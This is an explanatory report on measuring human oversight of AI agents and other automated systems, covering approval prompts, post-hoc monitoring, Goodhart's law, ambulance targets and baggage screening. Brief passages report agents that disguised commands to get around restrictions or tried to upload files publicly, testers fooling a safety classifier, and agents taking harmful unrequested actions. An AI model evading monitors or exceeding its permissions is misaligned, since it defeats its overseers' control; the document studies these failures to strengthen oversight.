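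Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

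Both companies acknowledge that their classifiers have limits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands.

### Review after the run

OpenAI also monitors its employees' coding agents after they have acted. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post by an OpenAI employee, reports that a model checks 99.9% of the agents' traffic and that higher-severity cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

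According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, this 30 minutes runs from when the agent finishes to when the monitor assigns a severity level. It is not a human response time, since a person may open the case much later. It is also separate from OpenAI's newer 30-minute limit for responding to the most severe alerts.

In about five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of runs and raised around 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day. A small team could read that many carefully. But a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce 1,000 alerts from ten million harmless runs, so the count alone does not show how many were justified. Some presumably were, since OpenAI describes agents that tried to upload files to the public internet or disguised commands to get around restrictions. The monitor also caught everything that employees had reported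 independently, although employees probably report the behaviour that is easiest to notice.

Reviewing the finished code is a larger job. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that agents quickly produce more code than people can review thoroughly. OpenAI therefore built an automated code reviewer. ZenML's *Deploying agentic code review at scale with GPT-5-Codex* (2025) reports that OpenAI's programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a rough measure of predictive value, and it is high compared with most alarms in this field. OpenAI achieved it by having the reviewer comment only on problems that were fairly likely to be real, which means it misses more bugs.

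### Does overseeing wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able they are to take over in the rare cases that matter.

They argue that this happens in several steps with AI agents. A user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while the agent produces plans and logs faster than anyone can read them, so the user starts approving by habit. Over months of delegating the work, the user also loses the skill needed to judge it. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that users check even less carefully.

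Habitual approval is the best supported of these steps, and Anthropic's experiment adds to the evidence. But a drop from 17% to 5% within a session is a loss of attention, which a break might restore, and does not show a loss of skill.

Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting damage comes largely from research on people who use AI to do their work. They cite, for example, a finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity, and describe it as initial evidence. Lower connectivity may just mean that the writing took less effort. Writing an essay with AI also differs from supervising an agent, although someone who no longer writes code will probably become worse at reviewing it.

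Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers that is closer to the subject. These developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Those shortcuts are risky, but people also took shortcuts when reviewing colleagues' code, so the study alone does not establish a decline. The training loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues label "potential". The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users is weak evidence against a decline, since the interruptions were not scored.

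Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they say, returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts while the person is still trying to follow its plan. They agree that explanations help, but doubt that better ones will solve the problem, because people seldom read them closely and may trust a wrong action more when it comes with an explanation. They also reply to the objection that better-behaved agents will need less oversight, saying that nobody has yet shown that agents can do without it.

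There is strong evidence that prompts wear out supervisors' attention. Supervising agents may plausibly erode expertise too, but this effect is largely unmeasured. Testing it would require following the same supervisors for months and comparing them with a group that kept doing the work by hand.

### Fewer, better-placed checkpoints

If people approve almost everything, asking them less often may reduce safety only slightly and save their attention for decisions that need it. OpenAI takes this view. Its user guide, *Auto-review*, advises companies whose agents trigger too many mundane reviews to adjust the sandbox first, for instance by adding a folder for scratch files. Under OpenAI's own settings, described in *Running Codex safely*, routine work continues without a prompt, but contacting an unfamiliar internet domain requires approval.

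Mitchell and colleagues disagree with this less than their title suggests. They too want developers to reserve people's attention for decisions that need judgement, and to let an agent finish a logical unit of work before someone reviews it. But they would also require more effort from reviewers at the remaining checkpoints, for example by asking them to record their own view before they see the agent's. They would have organisations schedule breaks, rotate staff and make people practise the work without AI. They acknowledge that users may dislike the extra effort.

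Knowing when errors arise can help in deciding where to put the remaining checkpoints. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. At the median, the error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came after a further 67% of the run. In a 50-step task, that would put the error at about step 9 and the visible failure more than 30 steps later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it.

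Reviewing the plan early would therefore often be better timed than checking the final answer. People also seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. But an agent may depart from an approved plan. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to trace the errors. They studied only failed runs, so their results cannot show how often an early checkpoint would delay work that was going well.

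Another approach is to let the agent's own confidence decide which cases a person sees. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a scan. The agent answered each question and stated its confidence. Answers above a threshold went through, and the rest went to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

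reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The researchers chose the threshold on one set of cases, then tested it on others without changing it. An arrangement qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the target.

Two of the 16 systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%, a difference of 96 cases per 1,000.

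An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent gets 270 of 1,000 cases wrong, and people review the 300 in which it is least confident, getting 90% of them right. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, about 81 of its errors will be among those 300. The other 189 go through, and with the reviewers' 30 mistakes the final reliability is 78.1%. If 150 of the agent's errors are among the 300 instead, reliability rises to 85% with the same amount of review.

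Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time and did not measure their accuracy. If reviewers in the second example were right only 75% of the time, reliability would fall from 85% to 80.5%. The required review percentages are therefore useful for comparing agents, but a hospital would have to test its own reviewers before relying on those percentages. It would probably also want a higher target than 76%, which allows almost one wrong answer in four.

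### Proposed metrics and missing numbers

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies that use AI to develop AI. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Six of the metrics relate most directly to this gap.

| Metric | What the company would record |
|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that oversight detects in a test environment |
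| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review, with severity and time until discovery |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI to undermine research, and how staff detected them |
| Researchers' time | Share of working time that people spend reviewing AI output |
| High-stakes decisions | Staff reports of how AI contributed and what oversight it had |
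| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take at each level of human approval |

Red-teaming gives a hit rate, and the retrospectives approximate a miss rate for ordinary work. Chan and colleagues expect the retrospectives to take the most effort, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in a research paper.

The retrospectives can also be misleading. Suppose a company sends its riskiest code to careful reviewers, who reduce the defective share from 20% to 10%. The remaining code gets no review, and 5% of it is defective. The reviewed code then looks twice as bad, even though review halved its defective share. Randomly assigning some comparable code to different levels of review would give a fairer comparison.

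None of the 14 metrics covers how fast a person can stop an agent or how many alerts are false. Companies do not appear to publish these figures either. Anthropic has released the 99.9th percentile of how long its coding agent works, but there is no matching percentile for how long users take to notice a problem and stop it. Other missing figures are:

- how long people spend on a permission prompt before approving it
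- what share of dangerous actions people miss in their real work, as opposed to a test environment
- how long a flagged run waits before a human reviewer opens it, and how often the alert proves to be true
- how any of these figures change when one person supervises several agents

Some of this information may exist inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public details of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI monitor their internal agents. Each company could redact the information it had shared and, before approving its release, could withdraw from the exercise without public notice.

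## How can meeting the targets weaken oversight?

People change their behaviour when someone judges them by a number. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

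In the payments company, a short time-to-veto is a fair sign that the supervisor is attentive, as long as nobody is trying to shorten it. Once managers set a target for it, a short time may equally mean that the supervisor has stopped reading the invoices.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a measure can break its link with the goal.

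The *regressional* version comes from chance. Any measure reflects both the goal and noise, so choosing the best scores partly selects for luck. Suppose supervisors' true median veto times differ by about 10%, and the company estimates each median from 20 drills. With σ = 0.6, chance moves each estimate by about 0.6 ÷ √20 = 13%. Only 0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.13²), or a little over a third, of the variation in the estimates reflects real differences between supervisors. Someone who appears to be 20% faster than average is probably about 8% faster. More drills reduce this effect but can't eliminate it, because every measure contains some noise.

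The harm from noise in a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the effect is weak when the gap follows a bell curve. If extreme gaps are common enough, a better score among the top scorers goes with a worse result. For example, a supervisor who cancels every payment without reading it would rank first for speed, which is an extreme gap between the measure and the goal.

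In the *extremal* version, the measure works in the ordinary range but fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. A better screen layout might cut a supervisor's median time-to-veto from 40 seconds to 25 with no loss of care, but a median of 5 seconds leaves no time to open the invoice.

The *causal* version arises when someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades by altering them. The payments company could take 3 seconds off every recorded veto time, without stopping any payment sooner, by ending the measurement at the click instead of the confirmed cancellation.

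Finally, the *adversarial* version involves other people with their own aims. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A supervisor with a bonus for fast vetoes might deal with the easy duplicates first and leave possible forgeries in the queue.

### Shortcuts for each indicator

A supervisor under pressure to be fast can cancel every flagged payment without checking it. That stops all the bad payments the monitor flags, but also about 100 harmless ones a day, and the company would soon tell the supervisor to cancel less. Letting doubtful payments through is the more dangerous shortcut. A supervisor who has spent 45 seconds on a difficult invoice can either cancel it, which adds a slow veto to the log, or release it, which adds nothing. The release counts as a non-response only if someone later learns the payment was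 bad.

The quickest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alert threshold, which also lets more bad payments through. Staff can also mute alerts about a supplier whose unusual invoices keep triggering the monitor, but a fraudster who later takes over that supplier's account will set off no alert. Developers might even train the agent until the monitor stops raising alerts, and some of the apparent improvement may then come from bad payments that look more ordinary.

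A company can take at least three shortcuts to raise its incident response compliance. The rate for serious incidents rises from 90% to 100% if a manager reclassifies the company's two late incidents as minor, if nobody declares them, or if staff start the clock only after they have confirmed what happened. In all three cases, the two suppliers learn about the fraud just as late.

All of this can happen without anyone lying. Severity levels and starting times usually leave room for interpretation, and people with a target to meet tend to interpret them in ways that help them meet it.

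### The share of bad payments stopped

The company cares about how many bad payments it stops, which depends on three things together:

share stopped = hit rate × share decided in time × share judged correctly

Each share counts only the payments that got past the previous stage. With the lenient threshold, a 20-second median and correct judgement in 80% of cases, the company stops 0.90 × 0.954 × 0.80 = 69% of bad payments. The 80% and the other judgement figures in the table are assumptions.

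| | Hit rate | In time | Judged correctly | Bad payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 95.4% | 80% | 69% |
| Median veto time cut to 10 seconds | 90% | 99.8% | 60% | 54% |
| Strict alert threshold | 70% | 95.4% | 80% | 53% |
| Strict threshold and perfect judgement | 70% | 95.4% | 100% | 67% |
| Strict threshold and 10-second median | 70% | 99.8% | 60% | 42% |
| Hold lengthened to 86 seconds | 90% | 99% | 80% | 71% |

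With both the strict threshold and the faster median, the company's reports would look excellent, because vetoes would take half as long and false alerts would fall from 100 a day to 10. But the supervisor would stop about four in ten bad payments instead of seven.

The strict threshold might improve judgement, because more of the alerts would be true. But even a supervisor who never made a mistake could stop only 67% of bad payments, a smaller share than at the start.

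Nobody knows how much accuracy a supervisor would lose by working twice as fast. Assuming a fall from 80% to 60% may be too pessimistic, but a much smaller loss would still do harm. The faster median raises the share decided in time by only 4.4 percentage points, so the company ends up worse off if accuracy falls below 76.5%.

By the same formula, improving judgement would help most. Perfect judgement would raise the share of bad payments stopped from 69% to 86%, while flagging every bad payment would raise it to 76% and making every decision in time would raise it to 72%. None of the three indicators measures judgement, which could easily be worse than 80%. In Anthropic's coding study, testers refused fewer than 14% of the dangerous commands.

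### England's eight-minute ambulance target

English ambulance services provide the best-documented example of a response-time target and its side effects. From 1996, their target was to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The target mattered little until 2002, when the government made it central to the annual star ratings of ambulance trusts, the public bodies that run the services. A trust with no stars faced bad publicity, and its chief executive could lose their job.

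*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares the trusts' reported results before and after the ratings began. There were 32 trusts in the first year and 31 in the last.

| Standard | Weight in the ratings | Trusts meeting it, 2000–01 | Trusts meeting it, 2004–05 | Result of the worst trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 | 42%, then 68% |
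| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 25 | 83%, then 90% |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 35%, then 27% |
| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 7 | 80%, then 70% |

The trusts improved on what counted most. Their performance on the other calls stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that some of the gain came from shifting effort between patients. The fall in the last row began before the government dropped that target, so even having a minor target did not prevent the decline.

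Some of the reported improvement was false. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, plotted each trust's calls by response time. In unaltered records, the number of calls declines unevenly as response times get longer, with no spike at eight minutes. Some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and too few calls just after it. To test whether the gap could be chance, inspectors used the number of calls that took between seven and eight minutes to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine. They concluded that staff had "corrected" times in about a third of trusts. One trust had a spike at every full minute, but only because its staff rounded the times they wrote down.

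The definitions also caused problems. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of emergency calls trusts put in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and that it was unclear when the clock should start. A Department of Health audit in 2006 found that six of the 31 trusts had recorded times inaccurately. Some started the clock late, and some changed a call's category afterwards to fit the time the ambulance had taken. These match the late clock start and downgraded severity in the payments example. At one of the worst offenders, control-room staff were still altering times three years after the inspectors exposed the practice.

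Trusts could also meet the target honestly and still serve patients badly. Staff told inspectors that a response one second late counted as a failure even if the patient was saved. NHS England (2015) reports that dispatchers sent ambulances before anyone knew what was wrong, sent several to one patient and recalled the slower ones, and repeatedly diverted crews from call to call. They also sent a car or motorbike to "stop the clock" for a stroke patient, who then had to wait for a vehicle that could take them to hospital. According to an NHS letter, staff in a rush wrongly classed many non-urgent calls as life-threatening, so ambulances were busy when someone really needed one.

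In a letter to the health secretary, NHS England (2017) warned that the target could lengthen response times and lead to deaths. Dispatchers were recalling one in four ambulances before they arrived, and ending this would free up to 15,000 responses a week.

### A mean and a percentile instead

Under an eight-minute limit for ambulance responses, a patient who has waited nine minutes already counts as a failure, and waiting another twenty makes the figure no worse, so the limit gives dispatchers no reason to hurry after eight minutes. In 2017 the government replaced the limit for the most urgent calls with a mean response time of 7 minutes and a 90th percentile of 15. Hunt (2017), then health secretary, said in *Thursday 13th July 2017*, a written statement to Parliament, that the government used these measures to manage long "tail" waits better.

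A mean response time counts every minute equally, so each further minute of delay still raises it. A 90th-percentile target limits the wait for most patients but doesn't measure how long the slowest tenth wait. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme Review* (2018) therefore added a count of calls that take more than two or three times the percentile target (30 or 45 minutes for the most urgent category).

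The reform also changed when the clock starts and stops. According to NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017), it now stops only when the most appropriate vehicle arrives, so a motorbike no longer counts if the patient needs transport. To give call handlers time to make better decisions, the health service allows them up to 30 seconds before the clock starts on the most urgent calls and up to four minutes on the rest. In an earlier pilot in south-west England, up to two extra minutes of questions let staff resolve more calls by telephone, and vehicles spent less time on the road.

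The new measures also have drawbacks. The 2018 review found that more people may be ringing back to ask when their ambulance will come, which keeps call handlers from answering new emergencies. In the most urgent category, the clock starts an average of 27 seconds into the call, so when the mean response time is seven minutes, callers wait an average of nearly seven and a half.

Better measures have not guaranteed better performance. Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* records a mean of 6 minutes 54 seconds for the most urgent calls in May 2019 and more than 10 minutes in December 2022. In July 2026 the mean was exactly 8 minutes and the 90th percentile was 14 minutes 23 seconds, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026). Services were therefore missing the target for the mean but meeting the one for the 90th percentile, and the government could have reported success if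 it had measured only the 90th percentile.

A fixed time limit distorts behaviour less when it matches a limit in the process itself, so the payments company has less reason to avoid one. Its payments become irreversible after 60 seconds, and a veto one second late is no more useful than one an hour late. A patient's chances decline gradually, with no sudden change at eight minutes.

### Uber's one-second delay

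On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and discarded its record of her previous movements each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second.

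Uber had built in this one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the danger or the operator time to take over. But the car gave no audible alert until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

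Immediate braking would probably not have prevented the collision. The car was travelling at about 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, and was about 22.5 metres away. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced its speed at impact to roughly:

√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22.5) = 7.3 metres per second, or about 16 mph

The actual speed was about 39 mph. The calculation ignores the time brakes take to engage, so the real benefit would have been smaller, but such a difference in speed can affect whether a pedestrian survives.

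The crash also shows how misleading it can be to measure response time from the alert. The operator took the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert, much faster than the quickest average in the 129 pooled driving studies, but only because the operator had already looked up and was presumably reacting to the sight of Herzberg. By delaying the alert, Uber had shortened the veto window to almost nothing.

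Uber removed the delay after the crash. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and criticised the company's safety management. A false-alarm target can lead to the same mistake when designers reduce needless interventions by making the system wait for more certainty, and assume that a person will act in the meantime.

### California's disengagement counts

A test driver who takes over from a self-driving car is vetoing the software's actions. For years, California required companies testing such cars to report these "disengagements" annually. A low count could come from good software, but also from a cautious company that drove very little or from drivers who were slow to step in.

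Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020) objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* that many of the public reports did not relate disengagement counts to distance or time. Five disengagements in 10 miles are very different from five in 10,000. They proposed using the mean distance and time between interventions, and tested both measures on a mail-delivery vehicle at the University of California, San Diego. Over about 90 kilometres of autonomous driving, the safety driver intervened on average once every 380 metres, or every 106 seconds. The average distance fell from 414 metres in summer to 283 in autumn, which the researchers attributed to heavier traffic and more pedestrians as students returned.

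Dividing by distance makes a small test programme comparable with a large one, but the temptation to intervene less remains. If a driver takes over half as often, the mean distance between interventions doubles, whether the software has improved or the driver has become more tolerant of its mistakes. A company could also double the distance by choosing quieter roads. In San Diego the same driver made every intervention, so the 380 metres partly reflect that person's caution. Counting vetoes as failures gives a company a reason to discourage them, although Paz and colleagues do not show that any company manipulated its reports.

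California's Department of Motor Vehicles has since moved away from the count. Rules it proposed in 2025 would instead require companies to report system failures that affect driving, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These measures depend less on a test driver's caution, but they create their own incentives. A company that wanted to report less hard braking could restrict its cars' braking, as Uber did.

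### Can a veto be too fast?

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group in Washington, the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between the detection of the aircraft and the missile's impact. The operator was formally in control but had almost no chance to question the system's recommendation.

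The army then tried to restore control by keeping launchers on standby, so that firing would need an extra human step, but it still shot down a second friendly aircraft. A tactical director ordered launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the command automatically started an engagement. The extra step added no human judgement about whether to fire, because the director either did not know the command would do this or had forgotten it under pressure.

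In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases the five-second minimum mainly on driving research, in which people needed about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of a situation and benefited from more time, up to about seven seconds.

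That is reasonable evidence that one second is too short, but weak evidence for five. A driver looking at a road has a simpler task than an operator who must decide whether a radar track is an enemy aircraft. ARI also cites a finding that identification suffered when position data were ten seconds old, and treats this as an upper limit on useful delay, but working with old data is different from having extra time to think. The Tornado case is also a problem for the proposal, since the operator may have had more than five seconds and still failed. ARI acknowledges that five seconds might not have saved the aircraft, and calls the figure a minimum that makes judgement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

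The most serious objection to a compulsory wait is that it could kill the people whom air-defence systems protect. Systems that protect vehicles from rockets must respond within milliseconds, and those that intercept mortar shells have only seconds. ARI would exempt them. But a British inquiry found that the Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for a missile aimed at radar sites, so an exemption for defence against incoming missiles could cover the accident that ARI uses to argue for the rule. A second objection is that an opponent with no such delay would gain an advantage. ARI replies that American systems already work with communication delays, and that Patriot and another air-defence system, Aegis, leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene.

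Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that a last-moment override should not be the main safeguard because it is least reliable when time is shortest. He says commanders should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, build that balance into the system, and have operators watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong. He answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for this by saying that a stressed person with seconds to decide would probably do no better than the machine.

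His answer is convincing when the operator sees only what the machine sees, but weaker when the operator has another source of information. A payments supervisor, for example, can phone the supplier. ARI also notes that people can recognise some tricks that fool software, such as tape on a stop sign that makes an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign.

The five-second rule concerns approvals, which can start something irreversible if made hastily. A hasty veto usually only delays something harmless. The payments supervisor can resubmit a payment cancelled by mistake, so there is little reason to set a minimum time for pressing "cancel". A minimum makes more sense for releasing a large flagged transfer, but it would become one more target, which a supervisor could meet by waiting without reading anything.

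### Why organisations still need targets

Wales had the same eight-minute ambulance target as England, which Scotland and Northern Ireland later adopted. None of these three published star ratings. Bevan and Hamblin report that they reached fewer than 60% of the most urgent calls in time, while England met 75% on average from 2003. When the Welsh service missed the target, the government lowered it to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed those too. Differences in overall health funding did not explain the gap.

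The inspectors estimated that falsification had raised any trust's result by at most 6%, compared with total gains of up to 20%. Most of the improvement in response times was therefore probably real. Bevan (2009) concludes in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that they have not.

Bevan was more cautious in the earlier paper with Hood, where they wrote that nobody knew how far harm elsewhere had offset the gains. In their worst example, a hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. It is also unclear how many lives the faster ambulances saved. A Scottish study estimated that reaching cardiac-arrest patients within five to eight minutes would raise survival from 6% to between 8% and 10%, but that estimate came from honest records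 made before the target applied.

Targets appear to work partly because results are made public. In an experiment that Bevan and Hamblin describe, researchers in Wisconsin published a quality ranking of one group of hospitals, sent a second group its results privately and gave a third nothing. The hospitals in the public ranking made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups, mainly because managers worried about their reputation. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that if nobody has a reason to manipulate a measure, probably nobody takes it seriously. They recommend designing checks against manipulation from the start, which England failed to do.

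An organisation that sets no targets can also lose control without noticing. A few months before the Tempe crash, Uber reduced the crew in each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but the NTSB found that the company rarely reviewed the footage. Even a crude weekly figure for how often drivers looked away from the road would have given managers a chance to act.

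## Which further measures show whether oversight works?

An organisation can meet its targets for speed, false alarms and incident response while stopping fewer bad actions than before. To detect this, it also has to measure how many bad actions the monitor misses, how often supervisors decide correctly, how many alerts get no effective response, how much harm still occurs, and how long it takes to stop the system completely. Ordinary logs contain little of this data, so the organisation has to collect most of it separately.

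### Checking payments that nobody flagged

At the lenient threshold, 9,891 of the company's daily payments raise no alert, and on average one of them is bad. If auditors checked 64 of those 9,891 at random every day, they would find a bad one about once every five months.

Auditors can search more efficiently by using the monitor's suspicion scores to choose which payments to check. In the bell-curve model, flagging 3.6% of harmless payments instead of 1% would catch about 0.6 more bad payments a day, so roughly 60% of the missed bad payments are among the 257 or so payments a day that score just below the threshold. Auditors who checked a random quarter of that group, again 64 a day, would find a bad payment about once a week. Since they check one in four, each bad payment they find implies about four in the group. At two minutes per payment, this takes about two hours a day.

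Some checks should still cover the low scores, because a kind of forgery that the monitor cannot detect at all would end up there.

Auditors also miss problems, and Raftari argues that a clean review is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its records were complete and that the search would have found a problem. The organisation can test its auditors by hiding known forgeries in the sample they review. If they catch eight out of ten, it can estimate the total number of other forgeries in the sample by dividing the number they found by 0.8.

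### Right and wrong decisions

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a supervisor's judgement. Of the 109 daily alerts, 100 concern harmless payments, so a supervisor who released everything without looking would be right 92% of the time. A supervisor who cancelled seven of the nine bad payments and five of the harmless ones would score only slightly higher, at 94%.

The company therefore needs separate figures for wrong releases and wrong vetoes. A second person can re-check each day's 12 cancellations and 20 of its 97 releases without seeing what the supervisor decided. At five minutes per case, this takes under three hours a day and uncovers about three wrong releases a week, which count towards the non-response rate.

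Harm is the measure closest to what the company cares about, but it is slow and erratic. About three bad payments a day get through, or 90 a month. If 89 of them cost $500 each and one costs $200,000, that single payment makes up over 80% of the loss, and the next month's loss may be far lower by luck. Suppliers may also take weeks to complain. The company should report the number of bad payments as well as the money lost, and update both figures after 90 days.

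The total damage should include the effects of wrong vetoes, such as penalties for paying a supplier late. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard for oversight is that people and AI together do better than either would alone. Testing this requires counting the harm that people cause by intervening.

### Fake threats in real bags

Airport screeners have a similar problem, since they almost never see a bomb. Many countries require a system called threat image projection, which tests screeners during their normal work. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag, matching the colour and brightness. If the screener spots the threat, a message explains that it was a test.

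The airport can then calculate each screener's hit rate. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average of 88% at one European airport, and about 80% to 90% in earlier studies. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they can work again. A screener who flagged every bag would have a hit rate of 100%, so the airport also needs to check the share of harmless bags that each screener flags.

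Some of the fake threats look unrealistic. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 images and judged that 34% had a visible editing fault or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 8% of the threats placed in bags and more than half of those placed among loose items in a tray. Screeners who learn to spot bad editing will score higher than they would against real weapons.

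Covert tests with physical objects can produce very different results. In a 2015 internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security, airport staff failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. That figure is not directly comparable with the 88%, because it comes from another country and covers the whole checkpoint, whereas projected images test only how well someone reads an X-ray.

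### Why people miss rare threats

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) brought it to wide attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that, in an artificial baggage-screening task, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold.

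The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, under invented names. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

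In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. Evans and colleagues think the radiologists were, if anything, more motivated when the patients seemed real. Either way, an announced test full of bad cases would have made them look much better than they were in daily practice.

In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the same effect in airport staff. The effect may be strongest for the rarest items. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

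Most of the low-prevalence effect seems to come from people becoming less willing to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose sharply, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) hardly changed. Small studies reported the largest shifts, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average.

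Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue instead that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander, based on an experiment with 60 people (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If they are right, breaks should help. European rules already require screeners to rest for at least 10 minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening, as Huegli and colleagues note.

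### Planting bad payments

Because of the low-prevalence effect, planted cases can change the performance they are meant to measure. If the company planted nine forgeries a day for one week, the supervisor would see twice as many bad payments as usual and would probably judge them more accurately. Planting one a day avoids most of this, because it raises the share of true alerts only from 8% to 9%.

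Alternatively, the company could plant many test cases all year round, as airports do. The improvement would then be real, because the supervisor would never go back to working without them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), with students who searched for a T among Ls. Scattering 50 test cases with feedback among 250 ordinary ones made the students better at finding targets in the ordinary cases, with no increase in false alarms.

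That benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. When students had to look for either a T or an O and the test cases contained only one of the two, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that this was because participants looked at no more items than before, but looked first at those resembling the more frequently planted target. If the company plants only duplicate invoices, its supervisors will probably not catch more forgeries.

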